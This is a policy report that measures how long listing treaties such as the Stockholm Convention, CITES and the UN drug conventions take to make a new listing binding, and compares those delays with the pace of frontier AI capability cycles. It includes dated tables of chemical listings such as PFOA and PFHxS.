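# How long treaty listings take to become binding, compared with the pace of frontier AI

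## What is being timed: listing treaties, their clocks and AI capability cycles

A listing treaty is an international agreement that controls dangerous or endangered things by naming them on a list. The main text sets out the duties, such as a ban on production or a permit for each export, and an annex lists the things they apply to. When a new pesticide or drug comes onto the market, the parties (the states and regional organisations that have joined the treaty) can extend the existing duties to it by amending the annex instead of negotiating another treaty.

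Governments could in principle control artificial intelligence in the same way, by agreeing on the duties once and adding particular AI capabilities to an annex as developers reached them. The design is worth copying only if governments can amend the annex quickly enough. Governments have used such procedures to list chemicals, wild species and drugs for decades, so the time those listings took can be compared with how fast the most capable AI models change. Both listing time and the pace of AI need definitions first, because each can reasonably be measured in several ways.

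### From nomination to legal duty

Most listing procedures follow the same order. A state or an international body nominates an item by formally proposing it. Experts examine the evidence and recommend for or against. A political body then adopts the change to the list by vote or consensus. The change takes legal effect some time later, and from that date the parties it covers have to apply the control.

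In March 2026, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs placed two synthetic opioids and one synthetic cannabinoid under international control, on the advice of a World Health Organization (WHO) expert committee (WHO, 2026). The committee had also reviewed coca leaf and recommended no change to its status, so the Commission did not vote on it.

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants covers toxic chemicals that last for years, travel far from where they were released and build up in living tissue. Article 3 obliges parties to eliminate production and use of the chemicals in Annex A and to restrict those in Annex B, while Article 5 deals with the unintended by-products in Annex C (Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)*, 2020). Any party may nominate a chemical, which a committee of 31 government-designated experts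 then reviews in three stages. The committee screens the chemical against scientific criteria, profiles its risk and evaluates possible controls, including their social and economic costs (Chasek, *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, 2025). The Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member governments, then decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by a three-quarters majority.

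By September 2024 the Conference had listed all 22 pollutants that the committee had put to it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2024). However, some uses of a listed chemical can remain lawful through exemptions, and Chasek notes that the Conference has sometimes allowed more uses, and for longer, than the committee advised. At its 2024 meeting the committee recommended eliminating the pesticide chlorpyrifos, with exemptions that included use against locusts, cattle ticks and termites, and its chair observed that the Conference might agree to more.

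CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, governs cross-border trade in wild animals and plants. The treaty text (InforMEA, *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*) forbids parties to allow trade in listed species except under its rules on permits and certificates. Appendix I lists species threatened with extinction, and Appendix II lists mainly species that could become so if trade were unregulated. Any party may propose a species for either appendix. The treaty's Secretariat then consults the other parties and interested bodies and gives its own recommendations; the article on amendments provides for no standing expert committee. A proposal passes if two-thirds of the parties voting yes or no support it. A single country may add a species to Appendix III without a vote if it already regulates that species at home and needs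 other countries' help.

Two conventions cover drugs, the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* of 1961 and a 1971 convention on psychotropic substances. The 1961 convention applies its general control measures to the drugs in Schedule I, so here too the treaty text sets out the duties and a list names the drugs they cover. According to *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a guide from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), a party or WHO may nominate a substance. WHO carries out the medical and scientific review, and the 53 member states of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs decide whether to schedule it.

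Under the 1961 convention, the Commission can only accept or reject WHO's recommendation, by simple majority. Under the 1971 convention, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the Commission's members. They may depart from the recommendation on economic, social or legal grounds, but must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings. A party without a seat on the Commission has no vote, but it can comment beforehand and ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision afterwards. Both conventions also allow provisional control, which applies temporarily while the full review is under way.

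A treaty built on lists can also contain a duty that applies before a substance is listed. Under Article 3(3) of the Stockholm Convention, parties that already assess new pesticides or industrial chemicals before use must regulate with the aim of preventing any that show the characteristics of a persistent organic pollutant, even if nobody has nominated them for listing. The duty is narrower than a listing because it does not bind parties without such assessment schemes, and each government applies the criteria for itself.

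### Six clock points

At least six dates in a listing's history could be the start or end of a measurement. The right-hand column below gives them for a hypothetical flame retardant.

| Clock point | What happens | Invented date |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Scientists or a surveillance system record the problem | January 2010 |
| Nomination | A state or body formally proposes the item for the list | January 2015 |
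| Expert recommendation | The reviewers advise listing | January 2018 |
| Adoption | The political body puts the item on the list | January 2019 |
| Binding control | A given party comes under a legal obligation to apply the control | January 2020 |
| National enforcement | That party's own authorities apply the control at home | January 2021 |

Binding control can take one year counted from adoption, or ten counted from the first report. Both figures are arithmetically correct, so an official defending the procedure can cite the first and a critic can cite the second.

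In this report, "listing lag" means the time from nomination to binding control, and "recognition lag" means the time from first report to nomination. Each was five years for the flame retardant. We separate them because a treaty body can shorten the listing lag by meeting more often or reviewing faster, but can do little about the recognition lag.

First reports are an unreliable starting point for timing because they record when somebody noticed a thing, which may be long after it came into existence. Countries report new psychoactive substances to an Early Warning Advisory that UNODC runs, and 147 countries and territories have reported at least one. In UNODC's *What are NPS?*, "new" means recently available, not necessarily newly invented. A panelist in CND Blog's *CND Intersessional* (2024), informal notes from a Commission meeting, called international drug scheduling "reactive rather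 than proactive" and timed it from the identification of a substance to the vote. That interval includes the whole recognition lag but stops at adoption, so it isn't comparable with a figure that runs from nomination to binding control.

Nomination depends on someone being willing to act. Article 2 of the 1971 convention (United Nations Treaty Series, 1976) requires a party or WHO to notify the Secretary-General when it has information that "in its opinion" may require control. Because that judgment is left to the notifier, a government can delay if it prefers to wait.

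Parties must be notified of a new listing before it becomes binding. In spring 2017 the Stockholm Conference adopted listings for three chemicals, among them the flame retardant decabromodiphenyl ether. The depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's official records, then notified the parties through the United Nations' *Amendments to Annexes A and C* (2017). The countdown to legal effect runs from that notice, not from the vote. Countdowns can differ even for listings adopted at the same session. The three drug listings of March 2026 share an adoption date, but decisions under the 1961 convention take effect when a party receives the notice, while those under the 1971 convention take effect only after a waiting period.

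Binding control can also start on different dates for different parties to the same treaty. Most members of the Stockholm Convention are opt-out parties, which are bound by a new listing unless they object in time. Others are opt-in parties, which declared on joining that no new listing would bind them until they ratified it. If an opt-in party ratifies the invented flame retardant's listing and becomes bound in January 2023, its listing lag is eight years. For an opt-in party that never ratifies, the lag has no end date. Under CITES, a government can enter a reservation to a species' listing, after which the other parties treat it as a non-party for trade in that species. A document that CITES prepared for its 18th conference had to deal with reservations that arrived after the deadline.

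National enforcement usually comes last, since UNODC points out that each country has to write international drug controls into its own law, but it can also come first. When the Stockholm committee discussed chlorpyrifos in 2024, 42 countries had already banned it, and by October of that year at least 65 countries and territories had their own legal responses to new psychoactive substances. A long listing lag therefore does not prove that an item went uncontrolled everywhere in the meantime. But until the listing becomes binding, countries have no common obligation to control the item, and the treaty does not require those that would prefer to do nothing to act.

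Leaving out items that are still pending makes a procedure look faster than it is, because slow items are the most likely to be unfinished. If a researcher had collected data on the flame retardant in January 2017, the record would have shown a two-year-old nomination with no outcome. Statisticians call this a censored case, because the researcher knows only that the wait exceeds two years.

### What counts as a capability cycle

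A capability cycle is the time it takes frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given moment, to change by a stated amount. The term has no definite meaning until someone specifies both the amount and the measure. Four measures are in common use, and another invented history shows how much they can differ.

Suppose that AI developers together release one frontier model a month. Only every third release takes the top score on an agreed test, so the lead tenure, the time each leader keeps its place, is three months. The length of task that the best models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, grows from one hour in January to two hours in September, so the doubling time is eight months. January's leader is a closed model, which its developer keeps on its own servers. A model that anyone can download for free reaches the same level the following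 January, so the open-weight lag is twelve months.

The same year therefore yields a cycle of one, three, eight or twelve months, depending on the measure. Release dates record when developers choose to put models on the market, but a release may add very little, and a developer may hold a strong model back. Lead tenure depends heavily on competition. Two well-matched firms can swap first place every few weeks by slight margins, while a firm far ahead of its rivals can keep it through a period of rapid progress. Doubling time tracks growth in ability regardless of who has it, although longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. The open-weight lag concerns access, and once copies of a model are on thousands of private machines, its developer cannot recall them, even if ordered to.

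Which of these intervals matters most depends on what the list would name. An entry for one particular model loses much of its point when a stronger model overtakes that model, so lead tenure matters most there. An entry for a capability above some threshold would still cover later models, though freely downloadable copies would remain a problem. Doubling time matters for both kinds of entry because it indicates how much capabilities will have advanced between the nomination and the day the control binds.

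### The question in exact form

Can a list updated at ordinary speed bind an AI capability while the control still matters? Ordinary speed means the full procedure, with no provisional control or other short cut. To bind means to place a legal obligation on the parties that have the relevant developers and computers on their territory; an amendment that covers everybody else would achieve little. The condition for success is then a simple inequality:

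R + L + E < W

R is the recognition lag, L is the listing lag for the parties that matter, and E is any further delay before those parties enforce the control at home. W is the window from the first report of the capability to the date after which the control could no longer serve its purpose. For the invented flame retardant, the left side is 5 + 5 + 1, or eleven years. R would be negative if a body nominated a capability before any model had shown it, which would give the procedure a head start.

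W is the hardest of the four to define because it depends on the control's purpose. If governments want to stop a capability from spreading, the window closes when the first good copy becomes free to download. If they want every company that sells the capability to apply certain safeguards, the window may stay open much longer, since a late rule can still change how those companies behave.

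## What the treaty texts allow: the shortest possible time to a binding listing

The legal minimum for L, the listing lag, is the shortest time from nomination to binding control that a treaty's deadlines and meeting calendar permit. Some treaty articles fix waiting periods in days or months, and others require steps that only a scheduled meeting can take. This minimum ranges from about three and a half years under the Stockholm Convention to almost nothing under the 1961 drug convention. These figures assume the ordinary route, without extraordinary meetings, votes by post or provisional control.

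### Stockholm: three committee meetings, a conference and a year's notice

Under Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention, a party sends its proposal to the Secretariat, which checks that it contains the required data and forwards it to the review committee. After screening the chemical, the committee must invite information from governments and observers, then circulate a draft risk profile for technical comments. It asks for more information before it evaluates possible controls.

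Article 8 sets no deadline for any of the three stages. The committee cannot properly finish all three at a single meeting because of the consultations, so the pace depends on how often it meets. The Conference of the Parties set up the committee in 2005, and the committee held its twentieth meeting in September 2024, an average of about one a year. If a chemical is nominated just before a meeting and clears one stage at each yearly meeting, it can finish review at the third, 24 months after the first. Chasek describes a year per stage as typical and adds that some chemicals take longer because the committee needs more information.

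The recommendation then goes to the Conference. Under Article 22(4), changes to the control lists follow the same procedure as new annexes, including the notice rule in Article 21(2). That rule requires the Secretariat to send parties the text of an amendment at least six months before the meeting that is to adopt it. In the most recent cycle, the committee met in September 2024 and the Conference opened on 28 April 2025, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025). That gap of seven months left the Secretariat about one month to send out the text.

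Article 19(2) lets the Conference choose how often it meets, and it has settled on roughly every two years. A footnote to Annex A dates the listing decisions to May 2009, April 2011, May 2013, May 2015 and May 2017. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annexes A and C to the Stockholm Convention* (2017) records that the eighth meeting took place in spring 2017. The twelfth took place in spring 2025, so the four intervals between them averaged two years.

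Under Article 22(3), the final one-year countdown starts when the depositary sends notice of the amendment, and the treaty sets no deadline for sending it. The 2025 Conference, which amended the entry for UV-328, an ultraviolet filter used in plastics, closed on 9 May. The United Nations sent out the notice of that amendment five months later, on 9 October, so the year ends on 9 October 2026. Translation may account for part of the gap, since the notice has to carry the text in six languages. The Stockholm Convention Secretariat's page *Text of the Convention* describes five of the six versions of the 2025 amendments as still being finalised.

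The legal minimum is then 43 months: 24 months of review, seven months to the Conference and twelve months of notice. A five-month delay in sending the notice, as in 2025, extends it to four years. Part of this time comes from habits that the parties could change without amending the treaty, because Article 19(6) leaves the committee's organisation to the Conference. If the committee met every few weeks and the Conference scheduled its own meeting accordingly, the treaty's fixed periods would still total eighteen months, with six before the vote and twelve after the notice.

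A binding listing may also leave some uses lawful for years. If a listing offers a specific exemption, a party can register for it. Under Article 4, the registration normally expires five years after the listing takes effect, but the Conference may extend it by up to five more years.

### Opt-out and opt-in parties

The one-year wait gives opt-out parties time to refuse a new listing in writing, and they can later withdraw the refusal. The treaty allows no reservations (Article 27), so refusal is the only way they can avoid being bound by the listing.

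Governments also need the year to change their own laws. When the European Commission (2003) proposed that the European Community approve the convention, it asked to be required to notify non-acceptance of any amendment the Community had not implemented within the year, so that the Community would not be in breach. Under such a rule, a party could opt out of a listing that nobody opposed because its legislature was too slow.

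For parties that have made an opt-in declaration under Article 25(4), a listing takes effect on the ninetieth day after they deposit their ratification. South Korea is an opt-in party. It accepted a set of amendments on 29 April 2026, and they bind it from 28 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Republic of Korea* (2026). The depositary had announced those amendments on 26 February 2024, so the one-year period for opt-out parties ended about seventeen months before the date the amendments bind South Korea.

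The two groups can become bound by the same listing years apart. Canada became bound on 1 August 2022 by listings that the Conference had adopted in 2011, 2015, 2017 and 2019, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (2022). The oldest, for the pesticide endosulfan, had been adopted more than eleven years earlier.

On the wording of Article 22(4), an opt-in party that ratified at once would be bound by the listing after 90 days, well before the opt-out parties' one-year period ended. But the rule sets no upper limit on an opt-in party's lag. L in the inequality is the lag for the parties that matter, so if one of them is an opt-in party, the treaty text does not determine when, or whether, a listing will bind it.

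### CITES: a deadline before the meeting and a deadline after it

CITES is quicker because it has no multi-year expert review. Under Article XV(1), a party must send its proposal to the Secretariat at least 150 days before a meeting of the Conference. The Secretariat must circulate the responses to its consultation at least 30 days before the meeting, so the consultation can fit into about four months. If the Conference adopts the proposal, it takes effect 90 days after the meeting for every party that has not entered a reservation by then.

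The Conference that met in Doha from 13 to 25 March 2010 considered 42 proposals, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Results of Proposals to Amend the CITES Appendices I and II* (2010). A government could have filed a proposal as late as 14 October 2009, and an adopted change would have taken effect on 23 June 2010, 252 days (a little over eight months) later.

The 90 days run from the end of the meeting, so a late notice cannot lengthen the wait. Under the Stockholm Convention and both drug conventions, by contrast, the countdown starts only when the United Nations sends the notice or a party receives it.

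Long gaps between meetings can delay a listing. Article XI(2) calls for a regular meeting at least every two years "unless the Conference decides otherwise", and the parties have allowed longer gaps. From the seventh meeting, in October 1989, to the fifteenth, in March 2010, meetings were about 31 months apart on average.

A country can submit a species for Appendix III at any time, without waiting for the meeting, and the listing takes effect 90 days after the Secretariat tells the other parties. One such change, reprinted in the United Kingdom's treaty series, took effect on 21 May 2023. The control is narrower, however, because the country is asking others to help enforce its own rules and cannot set a common standard for the species everywhere.

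### The drug conventions: binding on receipt, or after 180 days

Under both drug conventions, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs cannot list a substance until it receives WHO's assessment. WHO's expert committee meets about once a year, and neither convention limits how long the assessment may take.

The listing lag, measured from nomination, depends heavily on who nominates the substance. If a party nominates it, the lag includes the time WHO takes to review it. If WHO nominates it, UNODC explains, WHO has normally completed its review already and attaches its recommendations to the notification. The scientific work is the same, but the lag excludes it because it happens before nomination.

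The Commission holds its main session every March. The sixty-third ran from 2 to 6 March 2020 (United Nations, 2020), and WHO dates the sixty-ninth to 9–13 March 2026. Neither convention requires a minimum notice before the vote, but governments expect time to comment. Before the March 2020 session, the Commission's secretariat gave them seven weeks to comment on cannabis.

The two conventions differ on how soon a decision takes effect after the vote. Under Article 3(7) of the 1961 convention, printed in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1964), a decision takes effect for each party on the day that party receives notice of it. The 1972 amendments left this rule unchanged. Under Article 2(7) of the *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), a decision becomes fully effective 180 days after the Secretary-General sends it.

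Like the Stockholm year, the 180 days give parties time to object. During that time a party may give written notice that "exceptional circumstances" prevent it from applying all the controls to a newly listed substance, and it must state its reasons. The 1961 convention contains no such right, so it has no objection period. A party has 90 days to ask the Economic and Social Council to review a 1961 listing, but the listing stays in force during the review.

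The 1971 convention also allows only a partial opt-out. For a substance in Schedule I, the strictest list, an objecting party must still license manufacturers and traders, require prescriptions, follow the import and export rules, report statistics and punish violations. A party to the Stockholm Convention that objects is not bound by the new listing at all. Designers of a future list could copy the 1971 model, under which even objecting parties keep some obligations.

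The three listings of March 2026 illustrate both rules. The Secretary-General sent out the decisions on 29 May, eleven weeks after the session closed, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026). The two synthetic opioids, listed under the 1961 convention, came under control that day. The synthetic cannabinoid, listed under the 1971 convention, will come under control on 25 November.

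### Waiting for the next meeting

A legal minimum assumes perfect timing, with the nomination arriving just before the deadline for a meeting. Most arrival dates are worse than that. Suppose that meetings are M months apart and that nominations arrive evenly over the interval. A nomination that arrives t months after one deadline waits M − t months for the next, and t is equally likely to take any value from 0 to M. The mean wait is therefore

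(1/M) ∫₀ᴹ (M − t) dt = M/2

and the longest is M. With yearly meetings the mean is 6 months and the worst case 12. Meetings every two years give 12 and 24 months, and meetings every three years give 18 and 36.

For CITES, this wait adds to the eight months already counted. A nomination takes about 20 months on average if the Conference meets every two years, and about 26 if it meets every three. With a three-year interval, a government that just misses the deadline waits about 44 months, slightly longer than the Stockholm minimum, even though CITES requires no lengthy review.

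Under the Stockholm procedure, the committee meets every year but the Conference meets only every two years, so the Conference's schedule determines how soon a chemical can be listed. A chemical that leaves the committee in the autumn before a Conference waits seven months for that meeting, while one that left a year earlier waits 19 months for the same meeting. If both move through review at full speed, the earlier nomination doesn't lead to an earlier listing, but it does leave a spare year in case a stage overruns. M is therefore 24 months for the procedure as a whole, which raises the 43 months to 55 on average and 67 at worst.

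In practice, nominations don't arrive evenly. A government that knows the deadline can prepare its case and file it the day before, so the recorded listing lag will be close to the minimum. The waiting then happens before the nomination, where it counts as recognition lag, and the list doesn't change any sooner.

All of these figures are minimums. The treaty articles set the least time that must pass before a vote or after a notice, but they do not require experts to finish their work or a political body to approve a listing. Delegates were already consulting on WHO's cannabis recommendations during the Commission's 2019 session. The recommendations came before the Commission again in March 2020, and it did not vote on them until that December. In the Stockholm committee, a party may resubmit a chemical that failed the screening, which adds at least another round. Estimating how long a listing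 typically takes requires dated records of actual listings, including those that stalled.

The table gives each minimum in rounded months and assumes meetings every 24 months for Stockholm and CITES and every 12 for the drug conventions. It leaves out the time taken to send the notice, which was five months for the Stockholm amendment of 2025 and eleven weeks for the drug decisions of 2026. The last two columns add the wait for a meeting but still assume that each body acts at its first opportunity.

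| Route | Review | Calendar waiting | Legal waiting | Legal minimum | Mean if nominations arrive evenly | If the nomination just misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, opt-out party | 24 | 1 | 18 (6 before the vote, 12 after the notice) | 43 | 55 | 67 |
| CITES, Appendix I or II | Within the notice period | Less than 1 (the meeting itself) | 8 (150 days before, 90 after) | 8 | 20 | 32 |
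| 1971 drug convention, nominated by WHO | Before nomination | 0 | 6 (180 days) | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 1961 drug convention, nominated by WHO | Before nomination | 0 | 0 | Close to 0 | 6 | 12 |

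## Dated records of chemical listings: PFOA, PFHxS and others

Ten chemicals that the Stockholm Conference has listed since 2011 took between four and twelve years to go from their first committee meeting to a binding control, with a median of about five years (60.5 months). None was as fast as the legal minimum of 43 months, which is also counted from the first committee meeting. The pesticide endosulfan came closest, at 48 months.

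### Ten listings, stage by stage

The committee dates below come from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025), which describes the committee's work meeting by meeting. The notice dates come from the United Nations' treaty status record, where the depositary logs every amendment, acceptance and refusal.

The count starts at the meeting where a chemical passed screening, so the full listing lag, measured from nomination, is somewhat longer. Norway nominated PFHxS in 2017, and the European Union nominated PFOA in 2015. The committee screened each chemical in October of the year it was nominated, so counting from nomination adds nine months at most.

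PFOA and PFHxS are fluorinated industrial compounds often called "forever chemicals", and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (LC-PFCAs) are chemically similar to PFOA. Short-chain and medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (SCCPs and MCCPs) are additives for metalworking fluids, rubber, plastics and paint. Dechlorane Plus is a flame retardant for electronics and cars, and methoxychlor is an old insecticide.

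| Chemical and year of listing | Passed screening | Committee work | Wait for the Conference | Wait for the notice | Objection year | Total months | Binding on opt-out parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endosulfan (2011) | October 2008 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 48 | 27 October 2012 |
| SCCPs (2017) | November 2006 | 118 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 145 | 18 December 2018 |
| PFOA (2019) | October 2015 | 35 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 62 | 3 December 2020 |
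| PFHxS (2022) | October 2017 | 24 | 32 | 5 | 12 | 73 | 16 November 2023 |
| Methoxychlor (2023) | October 2019 | 27 | 16 | 9 | 12 | 64 | 26 February 2025 |
| Dechlorane Plus (2023) | October 2019 | 35 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 64 | 26 February 2025 |
| UV-328 (2023) | January 2021 | 20 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 49 | 26 February 2025 |
| Chlorpyrifos, MCCPs, LC-PFCAs (2025) | January 2022 | 32 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 59 | 16 December 2026 |

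The last row covers three listings that have the same dates and have not yet taken effect. All intervals are differences between calendar months, so each can be off by a few weeks.

SCCPs took twice as long as any other chemical in the table. For the other nine, committee work took up 49% of the total time. The remaining 51% came after the experts had finished, with 19% spent waiting for the Conference, 12% waiting for the notice and 20% in the objection year.

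Almost all of the delay in listing SCCPs came at the risk profile stage. The committee agreed in 2006 to draft the profile. The decision that listed SCCPs, printed in the Canada Treaty Series, cites a risk profile from the committee's eleventh meeting, in 2015, and an evaluation of possible controls from its twelfth, in 2016. The committee therefore spent nine years on the risk profile and one on the evaluation, and the treaty did not require it to finish sooner.

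Disagreement among the experts doesn't by itself explain such a delay. The committee was also divided over endosulfan, but it decided all three stages (screening, risk profile and evaluation) by majority vote. It finished in 24 months, the shortest time possible with yearly meetings.

### PFHxS: two years of review, four years of waiting

The committee also reviewed PFHxS as fast as its calendar allows. It found that Norway's proposal met the screening criteria, in a decision reproduced by InforMEA. It then adopted the risk profile in 2018 and recommended a ban without exemptions in October 2019. The Conference adopted the listing at its meeting of 6–17 June 2022. The depositary sent the notice, the United Nations' *Amendment to Annex A* (2022), on 16 November that year, and the listing became binding on opt-out parties one year later.

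The experts' work took 24 of the 73 months. The other 49, two-thirds of the total, came after they had made their recommendation.

The pandemic accounts for about 13 of those 49 months. On its usual two-year schedule, the Conference would have voted in spring 2021. The parties held meetings that year, but they postponed the PFHxS decision to the in-person meeting of June 2022. Another 19 months would have passed anyway, because the committee finished just after the Conference of May 2019 and the next was two years away. The notice took five months and the objection period twelve. Without the pandemic, the total would have been 60 months, almost exactly the median for the ten chemicals.

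After the delay, the Conference listed PFHxS in 2022 without exemptions, as the committee had advised in 2019.

### How the two-year calendar absorbs or multiplies delay

The gap between Conferences has also delayed listings when there was no pandemic. The committee finished evaluating hexachlorobutadiene and the chlorinated naphthalenes, both industrial chemicals, in 2013, after that year's Conference had met. The parties could not list them until May 2015.

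A delay in committee can also leave the date of a listing unchanged. In September 2022 the committee put off its decision on the risk profile for chlorpyrifos because some members questioned how severe the adverse effects were. In October 2023 it asked for more work on which uses of LC-PFCAs to exempt and on how to define MCCPs chemically. Each of the three chemicals was delayed by a year, but even if the committee had finished with them in 2023, the Conference would not have considered them until spring 2025.

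The pandemic affected methoxychlor differently, by pushing two committee meetings each from the autumn to the following January, so the committee finished its review in January 2022. The Conference met that June, too soon to give the six months' notice the treaty requires, and did not list methoxychlor until May 2023.

The 49-month figure for UV-328 understates the time taken because it leaves out some of the pandemic delay. The committee would normally have met in autumn 2020, but it screened UV-328 at an online meeting in January 2021, when the count begins.

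### From the vote to the legal duty

In 2009, the Conference voted in May and the depositary issued its notice three months later, in August. The gap has been longer after every later Conference that listed a chemical, and it reached nine months after the Conference of May 2023. With the one-year objection period included, binding control of the ten chemicals in the table began 17 to 21 months after the parties adopted the listings.

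The 2025 Conference produced two notices with different dates. The notice of 9 October 2025 covers only a new exemption for UV-328. The depositary communicated the listings of chlorpyrifos, MCCPs and LC-PFCAs in a separate notice dated 16 December 2025, which the United Nations published with the text of all three decisions. The depositary's notice determines when the listings become binding, so the date for these three is 16 December 2026. *Verdrag van Stockholm inzake persistente organische verontreinigende stoffen* (2026), published in the Dutch government's treaty gazette, Tractatenblad, gives 9 October 2026 for them, about ten weeks too early.

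### Countries that become bound later, or not at all

The totals in the table apply to opt-out parties that raised no objection. Eighteen of the convention's 186 parties are opt-in, including China, India, Russia, Canada, Australia and South Korea. A listing can therefore be in force for most governments without binding several of the world's largest economies. The United States has never ratified the convention and takes part only as an observer.

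South Korea has regularly accepted listings, including eight sets of amendments since 2009, according to the status record and a United Nations notice of April 2026. Under the treaty, each set becomes binding 90 days after acceptance. On that basis, each bound South Korea between six months and three years after it bound the opt-out parties, with a median delay of about 16 months. The PFHxS listing has bound South Korea since February 2025, 88 months after the screening, compared with 73 months for the opt-out parties.

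Canada has let listings accumulate, and the batch that became binding on it in August 2022 included endosulfan and SCCPs. Endosulfan, the quickest case in the table at 48 months, took 166 months to bind Canada, and SCCPs took 189 months, or nearly sixteen years. The batch also included the pesticide dicofol. The Conference had listed dicofol and PFOA together in 2019, but Canada had not accepted PFOA by March 2026.

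China ratified the listing of SCCPs in March 2023, and it became binding there in June, four and a half years after it bound the opt-out parties. By March 2026 the depositary had recorded no acceptance by China of the listings for PFOA, PFHxS or any chemical listed since. India had not accepted the endosulfan listing, more than thirteen years after it took effect elsewhere, and Australia had accepted none of the additions since 2009. These countries may control the chemicals under their own laws, but the listings do not require them to.

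An opt-in party can become bound almost as soon as the opt-out parties if its government prepares early. Slovenia ratified the PFHxS listing in August 2023, before the one-year objection period had ended, and became bound on 20 November, four days after the opt-out parties. By March 2026, only Slovenia and South Korea had accepted the listing, out of eighteen opt-in parties.

Opt-out parties can also become bound late if they refuse a listing and later withdraw the refusal. New Zealand refused the 2009 additions three days before the deadline and accepted them in December 2016, more than six years after they took effect elsewhere. Japan refused PFOA in November 2020 and withdrew its refusal in February 2025, so the listing took effect there 50 months late. It refused PFHxS in October 2023 and had not withdrawn that refusal by March 2026.

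Some of these refusals have little to do with opposition to the control. In November 2014, two days before the listing of the flame retardant hexabromocyclododecane was to take effect, the European Union declared that it could not accept the listing because its own legislation on the chemical temporarily conflicted with the decision. It expected to be ready by August 2015, missed that date because of internal procedures and withdrew the refusal in April 2016. Serbia, a candidate for EU membership that aligned its position with the EU's, had already refused in August 2014 and withdrew its refusal only in July 2017. The European Commission had foreseen this difficulty in 2003.

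### Listings that stalled

The table includes only chemicals that were listed, which makes the procedure look faster and more certain than it is. The Conference has listed every chemical that the committee has recommended, including the three in 2025. Nominations in the Stockholm system therefore fail or stall in the committee, where they leave no adopted decision to count.

Brominated dioxins and furans are a current example. Nobody makes these compounds on purpose. They form when people burn waste or recycle plastics that contain brominated flame retardants. Switzerland proposed listing them, according to a British government page on the *Revised risk profile*, and they passed screening in September 2024. A year later the committee could not agree on a draft risk profile.

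Members disputed how much evidence is enough for a whole family of chemicals. Up to 4,200 variants are theoretically possible, and laboratories have tested only some. The drafters had inferred the toxicity of untested variants from similar compounds, a method known as read-across. Members from China, India and the Maldives found the evidence unconvincing. Many other members wanted to proceed, citing the resemblance to chlorinated dioxins that the convention already lists. Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, pointed out that harm to either people or the environment would satisfy the treaty. The committee had resolved its disagreement over endosulfan by voting, but this time it deferred the decision and asked for more information. The secretariat's account, the BRS Conventions' *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025), stressed that the experts agreed that the compounds meet the criteria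 for persistent organic pollutants but disagreed about whether global controls were warranted.

The committee put a revised profile on the agenda for its meeting of 21–25 September 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2026). Even if the committee approves the profile then, it would not evaluate controls until 2027, after the next Conference. Down To Earth's *Global chemical review committee adopts guidance on insecticide methyl parathion* (2026) dates the next Rotterdam Conference to 19–30 April 2027, and the Stockholm Conference normally meets alongside it. The Conference after that is due in 2029. With seven months for the notice and a year for objections, the dioxins could become binding around December 2030, 75 months after their screening. Without the one-year deferral in committee, they could have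 gone to the 2027 Conference, so the deferral has set them back two years, whereas a deferral of the same length did not delay chlorpyrifos.

Listings have stalled for far longer under the Rotterdam Convention, which regulates trade in hazardous chemicals but does not ban them. Exporting countries must supply information about the risks of a listed chemical, and importing countries decide whether to let it in. The Conference can list a chemical only by consensus, so a few objecting governments can block a listing indefinitely. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, was first considered for listing in 2006, and objectors were still blocking it in 2022. A listing at the April 2027 Conference would come more than twenty years after the proposal. A three-quarters majority vote, which the Stockholm Convention allows when consensus fails, would prevent a few objectors from blocking a listing.

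Adding the brominated dioxins and chrysotile to the ten completed listings raises the median only from 60.5 months to 63, because a median does not depend on how long the longest waits last. The longest completed listing took 145 months, and chrysotile had already waited longer than that by 2022, with no end date. Five years is a fair estimate for a chemical that meets no determined resistance, but there is no upper limit in these records for a contested item under a consensus rule.

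### What the time bought

Long procedures might be justified if they produced better controls. The committee clearly spent some of its time testing the evidence. Members doubted whether plastic debris and seabirds could carry UV-328 to remote regions, so the committee prepared guidance on how to judge long-range transport. It deferred the risk profile for chlorpyrifos over doubts about the severity of the effects, then adopted it a year later. The Conference may also be more willing to accept recommendations that have been through such scrutiny, which would help explain why it has accepted all of them.

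Delegates added many of the listings' exemptions at the Conference, after the review was over. *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025), from the Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network, reports that the committee recommended seven exempted uses for chlorpyrifos in 2024, but the 2025 Conference granted 22 without asking the experts to examine the additions. The network campaigns against pesticides, but the annex to the decision confirms its total. The annex lists 18 crops, from barley to wheat, on which farmers may still use chlorpyrifos against particular pests, and four other uses, against leaf-cutting ants, locusts, cattle ticks and wood-boring insects in building foundations.

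When the committee next met, its members disagreed about what the Conference had done. Seppälä said several countries had examined their uses of the chemicals only after the committee made its recommendation, and that some sectors, including defence, had not supplied information. An observer from South Africa felt the Conference had undone the committee's work. The International Pollutants Elimination Network (IPEN), a coalition of environmental groups, complained that governments had asked for exemptions "just in case". Joswa Aoudou, the member from Cameroon, welcomed the Conference's flexibility and said the committee itself had passed over some well-supported requests in 2024.

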